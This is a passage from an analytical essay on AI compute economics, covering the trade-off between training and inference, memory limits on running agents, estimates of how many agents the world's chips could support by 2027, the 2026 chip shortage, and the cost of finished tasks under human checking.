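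Even 1.2 is probably too high, because it counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute needed to run a model once grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then need about a third as much compute per token, and c would be about 0.7. Both the correction and the data are rough. Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, and the comparison mixes models from different years, so better methods may explain some of the gap.

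The exchange also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use in customer conversations, the smaller one gained more. Harder tests generally favoured the larger model.

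*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mainly from theory. Extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when a task is easy and a good judge selects the answers, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In the mathematical model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training also increases the benefit of each additional attempt. Until that effect levels off, training is worth more than a fixed exchange rate would imply.

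In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of model size, training length and number of attempts. They gave each of 106 small language models the same inference budget, so a model with 37 million parameters got about 24 attempts for each attempt by one with 901 million. On a test of simple arithmetic reasoning, the smaller model solved 57.9 per cent of the problems and the larger one 18.4 per cent, although both had used the same training compute. Small models with unusually long training did best on all eight tests.

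This is good evidence that developers should plan training and inference together, but it does not give a value for c. In the scores, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that somebody can always recognise the correct answer. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Most of these estimates fall between 0.5 and 1.5. If the other assumptions hold, doubling both kinds of compute would then multiply output by 2.8 to 5.7.

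### Where the exchange runs out

Villalobos and Atkinson found that a single method of trading training compute against inference compute usually reduces one of them by about a factor of ten. Combining methods gives a reduction of 100 to 1,000 times at most, because many work in similar ways. A developer can therefore use extra inference to imitate a model with perhaps 100 times the training on some tasks, but this is practical only for its own research or a few customers. Beyond that range, more attempts by a poorly trained model achieve very little.

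Epoch AI points out that increasing returns are possible even if training and inference can be exchanged only within a limited range. Suppose c is 1 and a developer starts with one unit each of training and inference. Doubling inference doubles output. The developer can then switch to two units of training and one of inference, which produce the same output. Doubling inference again gives two units of each and four times the original output. Training stays between half and twice the amount of inference throughout, and the developer can repeat these steps.

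The argument depends on the exchange continuing to work as the totals grow, but at some point the exchange must fail. Writing a token takes at least one calculation, and if output kept rising faster than compute, the compute per token would eventually fall below that minimum. Every task also has some amount of training beyond which a better model no longer helps. The Hex programs reached this point as they approached perfect play, and the exchange disappeared. Easy tasks probably reach it first. For example, a program that already reads printed letters without mistakes gains nothing from more training.

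Training a model of the same size for ten times as long also requires ten times as many tokens of text, and the formula doesn't account for any limit on how much useful data exists.

Epoch AI sets price effects aside. Suppose customers buy 2 per cent more AI work whenever its price falls by 1 per cent. To sell four times as much work, a developer would have to halve the price, so its revenue would only double. If customers bought only 1 per cent more for each 1 per cent price cut, revenue would not rise. A government that uses the work itself would also gain less from each additional unit, because it will presumably do the most valuable tasks first. Chips may also become more expensive when a country tries to buy many of them quickly.

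The weakest assumption is that output is linear in inference compute. Replication justifies it when copies do separate jobs, such as answering different customers, but not when they work on the same problem. Epoch AI lists linear output among the unrealistic features of its toy economy, and there is evidence against it for teams of agents.

How much this matters depends on how quickly returns to copies diminish. Even if output isn't proportional to the number of copies, it still depends only on the product I × T^c, because training compute can be traded for inference compute. Suppose output grows as that product to the power b, where b = 1 is the linear case. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies output by 2^(b × (1 + c)), so returns to total compute are increasing only if b is greater than 1 / (1 + c). If c is 1, b has to exceed 0.5, so returns to copies can diminish somewhat while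 returns to total compute still increase. At b = 0.5, doubling all compute doubles output, just as doubling the budget for tanks doubles the number of tanks.

Higher output here also means more work of the same quality. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes the same one-for-one exchange but examines how good a model's answers can get. It concludes that multiplying inference compute would bring the same diminishing returns in test scores as multiplying training compute. The number of finished programs could therefore quadruple while the best program improves only slightly.

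### Dividing compute in GATE

Epoch AI built some of these limits into *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation might change the world economy. In each period, a planner who wants to maximise people's consumption over time divides the available compute between training and running AI. Compute used for training adds to the largest training run and benefits all later periods, while compute used for running AI supplies "digital workers" for the current period.

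Each task has a level of training, T*, at which a model can do it for the minimum running cost. With less training, the cost per digital worker is

minimum cost × (T* / T)^m

The exponent m is the same quantity as c. It defaults to 2 and can range from 1 to 4, based on Villalobos and Atkinson's figures. The default looks high compared with the newer measurement.

Suppose a task has a T* of 10^27 calculations and the largest training run so far is 10^26. At the default, a digital worker for that task needs 100 times the minimum compute to run. Doubling the training run cuts this to 25 times the minimum, so the same chips can run four times as many workers. Once the training run reaches 10^27, further training doesn't reduce the compute a worker needs for this task.

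GATE also limits how far inference can make up for too little training. By default, a task can use up to 100,000 times the minimum inference compute, which compensates for a training run about 300 times too small. If the training run is even smaller, AI cannot do the task.

Because GATE includes weak links, adding digital workers to one automated task raises total output by less and less. The planner therefore has a reason to keep training after the automated tasks take little compute to run, since a larger training run can make it possible to automate new tasks.

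## How many copies of a model the world's chips can run

The number of agents that the available chips can run at once is

agents = chips × share of chips used for inference × agents per chip

Outsiders have to estimate how many chips there are and how their owners use them. The number of agents per chip is harder to estimate, because it depends on the model, the length of the tasks, the speed each agent needs and the chip's design. In one test, a recent Nvidia chip ran about 40 times as many agents as a chip from the previous generation.

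### Sharing the weights between users

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the user's text, and the chips can process all the tokens in parallel. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

To generate each token, chips have to move the model's weights from memory into the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example in which Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Serving a single user, the rack could generate at most about 1,150 tokens a second, and its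 arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time.

When chips serve many users in a batch, they read the model's weights once to write the next token for everyone in the batch. An extra user therefore adds some arithmetic but no extra reading of weights.

Each user does need some private memory. When the model processes a token, it calculates numbers, known as keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. In the example, a session averaging 8,500 tokens has a cache of about 0.28 gigabytes, which the chips must read in full for each new token.

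To write 1,000 tokens for each of B users, the rack needs at least

868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the weights a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds, regardless of the number of users. The other term is the time it takes to read the users' caches. This formula gives the values in the table.

| Users in the batch | Time to write 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
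|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 11,500 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.30 seconds | 770 | 668,000 |

Going from one user to a hundred slows each user by only about 5 per cent. While data is moving from memory, the rack can also use its spare arithmetic capacity to process the next users' prompts. At about 870 users, arithmetic takes as long as moving data. Beyond that point the rack's total output stops rising, and each new user only slows down the others.

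These speeds are theoretical limits. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related model, the chips achieved about 30 per cent of their stated memory speed and 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed, and lost another 5 milliseconds at each step. Developers recover some of the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With these corrections, the estimate for a rack is about 400,000 tokens a second.

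### Why long tasks need so much memory

An agent's session takes up far more cache than a short question does. A coding agent's context, for example, includes the files it has opened, the commands it has run and the errors it got back. Kimi K2.6 needs about 33 kilobytes of cache per token, so a session of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.2 gigabytes. A hypothetical system with 10,000 gigabytes of memory would have 9,500 left after loading the weights, enough for about 34,000 sessions of 8,500 tokens or only 2,300 sessions of 128,000 tokens.

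Long texts also take more arithmetic. If the rack had to process 25,000 tokens from scratch for every request, arithmetic would become the limit at about 130 users. But agents mostly return to text that is already in the cache, which saves the arithmetic and leaves memory as the main constraint. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 and humans used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its split between agents and humans is a guess based on patterns of use. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that over 95 per cent of tokens were already in the cache in a large set of agent sessions, which they released for testing hardware.

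Model designers already accept extra arithmetic to save memory. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form, which makes the cache much smaller but roughly triples the arithmetic needed to refer back to earlier tokens. Hardware designers free memory on each chip by linking more chips and dividing the weights among them. 500 gigabytes of weights take up about 63 gigabytes per chip when spread over eight chips but only about 7 when spread over 72, which leaves much more room for caches.

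No single design suits every kind of work, though. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic an agent needs relative to memory varies a lot with the model and the task, and argues for data centres that mix kinds of hardware.

### AgentPerf and the cost of speed

The most direct measurement of agents per chip comes from AA-AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test replays sessions in which AI models fixed problems in public code repositories. The model under test reads between 5,000 and 131,000 tokens per request, averaging about 27,000. The test adds a realistic pause after each tool use, typically about a second.

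At its launch, the test raised the number of simultaneous agents until the system became too slow. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, the least demanding standard that Nvidia lists requires 30 tokens a second or more on three quarters of requests, and a first token within 10 seconds on 95 per cent of them. Nvidia published these results for that standard:

| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
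|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

The gap is smaller per megawatt because the newer chip uses more electricity. The figures imply about 940 watts for each GB300 and 540 for each H200. Artificial Analysis counts only the power used by the chip and its memory, so a data centre, which also has to power cooling and networks, would support fewer agents per megawatt. Nvidia sells both chips and has more reason to tune its software for the newer one.

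A faster agent takes up a larger share of a chip. Forkast reports that the GB300 system supports 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, while Nvidia's figure is 61,400 at 30. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens a second either way, so running each agent 50% faster meant running a third fewer of them. (The two sources list different speed standards, so the results may come from different set-ups.) At much higher speeds, the same percentage speed-up probably removes a larger share of the agents, because each batch has to be so small that few users share each read of the weights.

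Artificial Analysis has since replaced the single count with a curve of total output against speed per agent. This is a better measure because a count of agents means little without their speed. A government would choose one point on the curve to have a few hundred agents respond to a cyberattack within minutes, and another to have millions check tax returns overnight.

### Hundreds of millions of agents by the end of 2027

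*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's hardware could support. It summarises a longer Epoch AI study, *Estimating the agent population*. Li and Bye start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300 chips, or chips of equal capacity, the industry could produce, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

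An agent can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent supplies as many hours as 4.2 employees. The table gives the results, with the number of top-tier agents calculated from the number of employees.

| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time employees working the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 33 to 167 million | 140 to 700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

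By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Even by the low estimate, copies of the best models would work more hours than all of them combined.

If the DeepSeek figure uses AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per chip, it implies about 33 million GB300 equivalents, each able to run between one and five top-tier agents. That number is plausible. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI count of about 20 million AI chips in data centres in August 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. Many of those chips are weaker than a GB300, but if the trend continued, there would be nearly 70 million AI chips by the end of 2027.

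The headline numbers assume that all these chips run agents, so the share used for inference in the formula is 1. But developers need many of their chips for training and experiments, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume only 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. If the same share ran agents, there would be about 380 million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 7 to 33 million running the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the figure of nearly 2 billion as an upper bound.

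Other shortages could lower the number further. Finished chips may sit unused if data centres to house and power them aren't built fast enough. Agents also need ordinary processors to run their tools, such as the programs they write and test. According to Quartz (2026), the chipmaker AMD says that data centres for chatbots needed one ordinary processor for every four to eight AI chips, and that the ratio for agents is approaching one to one. AMD sells these processors, so it has an interest in high forecasts.

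### Earlier estimates, from brains and from tokens

The older method estimated the number of AI workers by dividing the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, which Erdil and Besiroglu guessed was 10^15 calculations a second. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could perform about 10^25 calculations a day for inference. At 10^15 calculations a second, a brain performs about 10^20 a day, so by this method, OpenAI could run roughly 100,000 AI workers.

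Epoch AI preferred to count tokens. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, and used 44 per cent of that capacity for inference. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token. These figures implied 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT usage figures suggested about 20 trillion, and combining the two estimates gave 19 trillion.

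The next step was to decide how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a model may need more tokens than that to do the same work. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. The table compares the results for OpenAI.

| How the estimate defines a worker | Digital workers |
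|---|---|
| Calculations in a human brain | about 100,000 |
| Tokens at the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needed for a day of software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |

From the two token methods, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (It calls the brain-based figure about 500 times smaller, but the numbers it gives differ by a factor of only 70.)

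The methods disagree so much because running GPT-5 takes far less computation than simulating a brain would. To produce tokens at the speed of human thought, GPT-5 needs about 1 to 5 trillion calculations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the 10^15 assumed for a brain. But GPT-5 cannot do everything a person can, so this doesn't make it hundreds of times more efficient than a person. The token methods count workers only for the tasks that models can already do, while the brain-based method was meant for an AI that could do every task a person can.

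AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6 per cent of its compute. That is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast depends on much more efficient models as well as more chips.

The 2025 figures can also be used to check the hours in Li and Bye's estimate. An agent writing 30 tokens a second without a break produces 18 million tokens a week. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, a person's five-day week of work takes 4 to 40 million tokens, so the agent does the work of 0.5 to 4.5 people. The hours-based figure of 4.2 is near the top of that range. Agents also produce fewer than 18 million tokens a week in practice, because they have to wait for their tools. The estimate of 8 billion worker equivalents is therefore probably too high, unless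 DeepSeek V4 Pro needs far fewer tokens per task than GPT-5 did.

### Capacity for agents has grown faster than raw compute

Because memory matters so much, calculations per second are a poor guide to how many agents the world can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that takes account of memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and the chip has to process about 1,000 new ones.

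Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of raw compute, grew 2.6-fold. The study compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. A Russian news report on the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure.

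Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026 these chips provided about 73 per cent of the world's capacity to run agents but 50 per cent of its peak arithmetic. A country's share of agents can therefore differ considerably from its share of peak arithmetic, depending on how new its chips are.

The index rates a GB300 at 8 times an H200, far below AgentPerf's ratio of 41. Part of the gap probably comes from AgentPerf's minimum speed. An H200 system that can barely reach 30 tokens a second has to keep its batches very small, so it loses most of the benefit of sharing the weights. The index also estimates what the hardware could do with ideal software. In a check with the newer model Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half the calculated output. Neither ratio holds for all work, but the H200 is clearly much worse at running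 agents than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Capacity is unlikely to keep growing this fast. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, should have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, whereas the GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the H200.

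### The shortage of 2026

Demand grew even faster. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips in existence at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million tokens a second (for agents with long contexts) and 20 billion (for short requests) with a model like Kimi K2.6. Epoch estimated potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year, and demand about 10-fold.

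The demand estimate is by far the weaker of the two. It relies partly on some of the heaviest users, such as Apple engineers with a daily allowance of up to $300 in tokens, and assumes that every developer who uses AI daily might use as much. The tenfold growth figure comes from token counts at Google and across the industry, which include tokens from small, cheap models. But the shortage it predicted for agents was already visible.

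The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that as of April, the service businesses use to access Anthropic's Claude models had been available 98.95 per cent of the time over 90 days. It was therefore down for about 23 hours, while the usual standard of 99.99 per cent would allow 13 minutes. Some customers moved to OpenAI, which was also short of compute. Outside developers' use of OpenAI's models had risen from 6 to 15 billion tokens a minute between October and the end of March, and the company decided to close its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products.

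Companies also rationed access. GitHub set new limits on its coding assistant, and the coding company Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. Anthropic changed its usage limits and offered double allowances at quiet times to spread the load, since chip capacity left unused at night cannot be saved for the next morning.

The price of renting a Blackwell chip also rose 48 per cent in two months, from $2.75 an hour to $4.08 in April. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had raised its prices by more than 20 per cent towards the end of 2025, and it began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers instead of one-year ones. At $4.08 an hour, renting one chip for a full year costs about $36,000. If that chip runs 57.5 agents, each costs about $620 a year, but if it can run only one, that agent has to be worth the full $36,000.

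Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to an overview in Epoch AI's *Publications* updated that month, even though the computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google had doubled between the second and third quarters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its spending was growing about 4 times a year and OpenAI's about 3 times, while the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The two companies were therefore probably taking a larger share of the world's chips, paying more for each unit of compute, or both.

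In April, analysts at Bank of America expected the shortage to last until at least 2029. According to Tom's Hardware, the memory manufacturer Micron expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, and customers to pay more than in 2026. Micron profits from high prices, but its forecast fits the growing need for caches. Until manufacturers can make more memory, a developer that wants to run more agents has to outbid other users for chips, accept slower agents, or find a model that needs less memory per agent.

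## Why better models still cost more to run

A developer that is short of memory can run more agents by switching to a model that needs less of it. Li and Bye estimate that at the end of 2027 the same chips could run either 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro or 33 to 167 million on the most capable models, which is about 11 to 57 DeepSeek agents for each top-tier one. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a slightly higher maximum of 171 million top-tier agents, which still leaves the lower ratio at about 11.

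By comparison, a Tiger tank cost as much as 2.4 Panzer IVs, so running AI models brings back a similar choice between quality and quantity. The ratio of agents may overstate how much more hardware the better models need. Epoch AI used the cost of an hour of agent time as an input, so some of the gap could come from higher profit margins on the best models.

### Larger models and longer answers

A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, and its weights and caches take up more memory. Take the hypothetical system with 10,000 gigabytes of memory, which had room for 2,300 long sessions of Kimi K2.6. Suppose its owner switches to a model with ten times the weights and twice the cache per token. The weights now fill 5,000 gigabytes, and the rest holds about 600 sessions. Memory alone cuts the number of agents by a factor of almost four, and if arithmetic is the limit the cut could be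 as large as ten. (Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which saves arithmetic but not memory.)

Better answers also tend to take more tokens. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a 2026 study of coding agents, an agent given only the original bug report solved one programming problem 47 per cent of the time at low thinking effort and 99 per cent at high effort. Agents given structured descriptions of that problem had a combined solve rate of 99.6 per cent, so a clearer brief may help as much as extra thinking. The agents solved the other four problems nearly every time at almost any setting.

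A longer answer occupies memory for longer, and its cache grows along the way. Suppose a session starts with p tokens in the cache and writes n more at v tokens a second, and each token takes k gigabytes of cache. The session then uses

k × (p × n + n²/2) / v

gigabyte-seconds of memory. If the cache starts empty, writing twice as many tokens takes four times as much. For an agent with 100,000 tokens already in its cache, going from 10,000 new tokens to 20,000 takes only 2.1 times as much, because the old text dominates.

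A larger model reduces the number of agents that can run at once. Longer answers mostly keep each agent busy for longer, so the same number of agents finishes fewer tasks.

### Fewer copies on the first day

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that progress from longer answers would reduce the impact of each new model. When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the training chips to run a huge number of copies at once, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put in the millions. But if the new model owes its ability to 100 times more inference per task, those chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks as they could with an equally able model that didn't need the extra inference. Whether the developer runs fewer copies or slower ones, it gets the same amount of work per day. A workforce equivalent to 50 million people, as forecast in AI 2027, would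 shrink to the equivalent of 500,000.

The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people. Using 100 times as much inference can make a system up to 100 times as expensive to run, so one that would have done a day's work for $10 could cost $1,000. Its developer could still show it to a government or study its safety, but would struggle to replace workers at a profit and use that profit to buy chips for more copies.

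A larger model costs more to run on every task, but its owner can change the amount of inference compute from task to task. Ord suggests that a user might spend 1,000 times as much on inference for a hard mathematics problem as for a simple one. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. A country with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run a few agents at very high effort and a much larger number at low effort for routine work.

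Ord presents all this as one scenario, in which training adds little and most progress comes from inference after deployment. Recent progress doesn't look much like that, judging by cost data from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The cost of models' successes has not risen relative to human labour as tasks got longer, as it should have if models could manage longer tasks only at great expense. Progress was also just as fast when Redwood counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. Redwood acknowledges a strong selection effect, because models pass few long tasks and probably pass the cheap ones. The data therefore can't rule out that many of the remaining tasks would be very expensive to solve.

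### Training the extra thinking into the next model

Developers can also use extra inference during training, where it adds to the fixed cost, F(q), instead of the marginal cost, m(q).

Suppose extra thinking adds $1 to the cost of each task, and customers submit a billion tasks. The extra thinking then costs $1 billion in total. If the developer can instead train the next model to give equally good answers directly, it needs the extra thinking only for the training examples. Ten million examples would cost $10 million, plus the cost of the training itself.

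Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. Its neural network looked at a position, suggested moves and estimated who was winning. To improve it, DeepMind repeated three steps:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, using a search that called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search made them much stronger and much more expensive to run.
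2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next round of games.

After 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network had started from random play, and its final version reached 3,055 without search, which is professional strength.

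Training had moved much of the search's strength into the weights, but far from all of it. Without search, the network was rated 2,130 Elo points lower, and by the standard formula a player that far behind can expect to score about one point in 200,000 games. The strongest possible Go player still had to spend compute on search at every move.

It is unclear how well this works for language models. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of its predecessor, o1. The method suits mathematics and programming best, because a computer can check the answers and discard the bad ones before training. In other fields, the gains may level off quickly or require a larger model at each round. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had visibly repeated AlphaGo Zero's improvement with a language model, and he took that as a reason for caution.

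### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Even when a developer can't use training to remove the need for extra inference, the extra cost may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* makes this point in reply to Ord.

Estimates differ widely on how quickly the price of a given level of performance is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that, among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It compared the cost of whole tests, which accounts for newer models using more tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimated that the price has fallen by a factor of about 13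 a year since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 list prices with test scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 10 to 59 per cent. The whole decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. Individual models barely got cheaper after their release, and the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 per cent a year. Half of the decline happened in two months of 2025, and there was none between January and July 2026.

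The table shows how long the gap between top-tier and cheap agents would take to close at each rate, assuming the gap in price equals the gap in numbers.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Years to close an 11-fold gap | Years to close a 57-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 5 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 10 times | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13 times | 0.9 | 1.6 |
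| Zhu | 40 per cent | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Gundlach, Emberson and their co-authors track the best deals available, so their rates apply to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model reaches the same score. Zhu measures the whole market, including models that are poor value. A government deciding how many agents it can afford can pick the best deal, so the faster rates, which are based on those deals, are probably its better guide.

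There are two reasons to expect the gap to close more slowly than those rates imply. First, prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower margins, and neither lets a country run more agents on the chips it already has. Second, test scores may overstate how good newer models are. Zhu checked nine of the tests that link older models to newer ones and found signs in six that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the models' ranking, but it made the annual decline much smaller under two of his three statistical methods.

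The best models at any moment also remain expensive. If a country needs agents of a fixed standard, say to process tax returns, it can wait a year or two and run many times as many for the same money. But it has to keep paying for the newest model if it needs to beat a rival's best one.

### Why the price of a token can mislead

List prices are a poor guide to what a finished task costs, because types of token differ in price and models differ in how many tokens they need. In the study of coding agents, cached text made up 90 per cent of the tokens at low effort but only 27 per cent of the bill at Kimi K3's list prices, while output made up less than 4 per cent of the tokens and 54 per cent of the bill. These shares imply that, compared with a cached token, a new input token cost ten times as much and an output token 50 times as much.

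At maximum effort a larger share of the tokens came from the cache, so the average token was about a quarter cheaper. The average price per token is misleading on its own because it makes maximum effort look like the economical setting. Token counts without prices are also misleading, because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cached ones.

Zhu's price index has a similar limitation. It uses a ratio of three input tokens to one output token and leaves out discounts for cached text, which is reasonable for a chatbot but not for a coding agent.

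An agent's running cost also depends on how many steps it takes, so two agents with the same success rate can cost very different amounts to run. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 72.7 per cent of tasks and people on 72.4 per cent. But *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) cites research finding that agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task.

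Published costs per task sometimes leave out failed runs. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, averages cost only over runs that finished without a technical error and drops tasks with no such run. This is a sensible way to compare token use, but users also pay for runs that crash, so it makes an unreliable model look cheaper than it is.

There is little evidence on how the price per completed task has changed across the whole market. After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish that it had fallen. His data were too limited to show much either way, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it applied to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so his result doesn't contradict their estimate.

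### When the better model is cheaper per finished task

Let a be the cost of one attempt by the AI, h the cost of having a person check it, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the checker always recognises a correct answer and the agent keeps trying until it produces one, the average number of attempts is 1/p, and a finished task costs

(a + h) / p

If an attempt by a cheap model costs $0.20 and a top-tier model costs 11 to 57 times as much, an attempt by the top-tier model costs $2.20 to $11.40. This example uses the success rates of 47 and 99 per cent from the coding problem above, although those came from different effort settings rather than different models. The checker is an engineer who earns $60 an hour.

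| Time to check each attempt | Cheap model | Top-tier model at 11 times the price | Top-tier model at 57 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a program checks for free) | $0.43 | $2.22 | $11.52 |
| 10 minutes | $21.70 | $12.32 | $21.62 |
| 30 minutes | $64.26 | $32.53 | $41.82 |

When checking is free, the cheap model wins easily. A perfect model at 11 times the price would be worth buying only if the cheap one succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time. Human checking reverses the result, because the engineer has to read the failures as well as the successes. Writing A and P for the cost and success rate of the better model, it is cheaper per finished task whenever

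h > (p × A − P × a) / (P − p)

In the example, the threshold at 11 times the price is $1.61, or less than two minutes of the engineer's time. At 57 times the price, it is $9.92, or about ten minutes.

If nobody checks the work, the cost of mistakes replaces the cost of checking. An attempt costs a + (1 − p) × D on average, where D is the damage from a wrong answer. The top-tier model is the better choice if a mistake costs more than $3.85 when the model's price is 11 times as high, or more than $21.54 when it is 57 times as high. Many errors in accounts or software cost far more than that.

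The better model has no such advantage on easy work. If both models succeed equally often, the cheaper one costs less no matter how long checking takes. This was probably the case for most problems in the coding study.

The formula overrates the cheap model on the hardest work because it assumes that every new attempt has the same 47 per cent chance of success. A 47 per cent average could also mean that the model always solves about half of the tasks and never solves the others. In that case, retrying the unsolved tasks is useless, however low the model's price.

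Checking a model's work also takes engineers' time, and engineers can't be copied the way models can. If each attempt takes ten minutes to check, finishing a million tasks would take about 355,000 hours of engineers' time with the cheap model and about 168,000 with the top-tier model. A country with spare chips but few engineers would then do better with the top-tier model, even at 57 times the price, because engineers' time would limit how many tasks it could finish.

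## How much each additional copy adds

Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles output when each one has a separate job, but on a single hard problem, output usually grows much more slowly than the number of agents. The rate of growth depends on whether the agents divide the problem, pool their answers, or each attempt the whole problem while a program keeps the best result.

### Dividing one job among many agents

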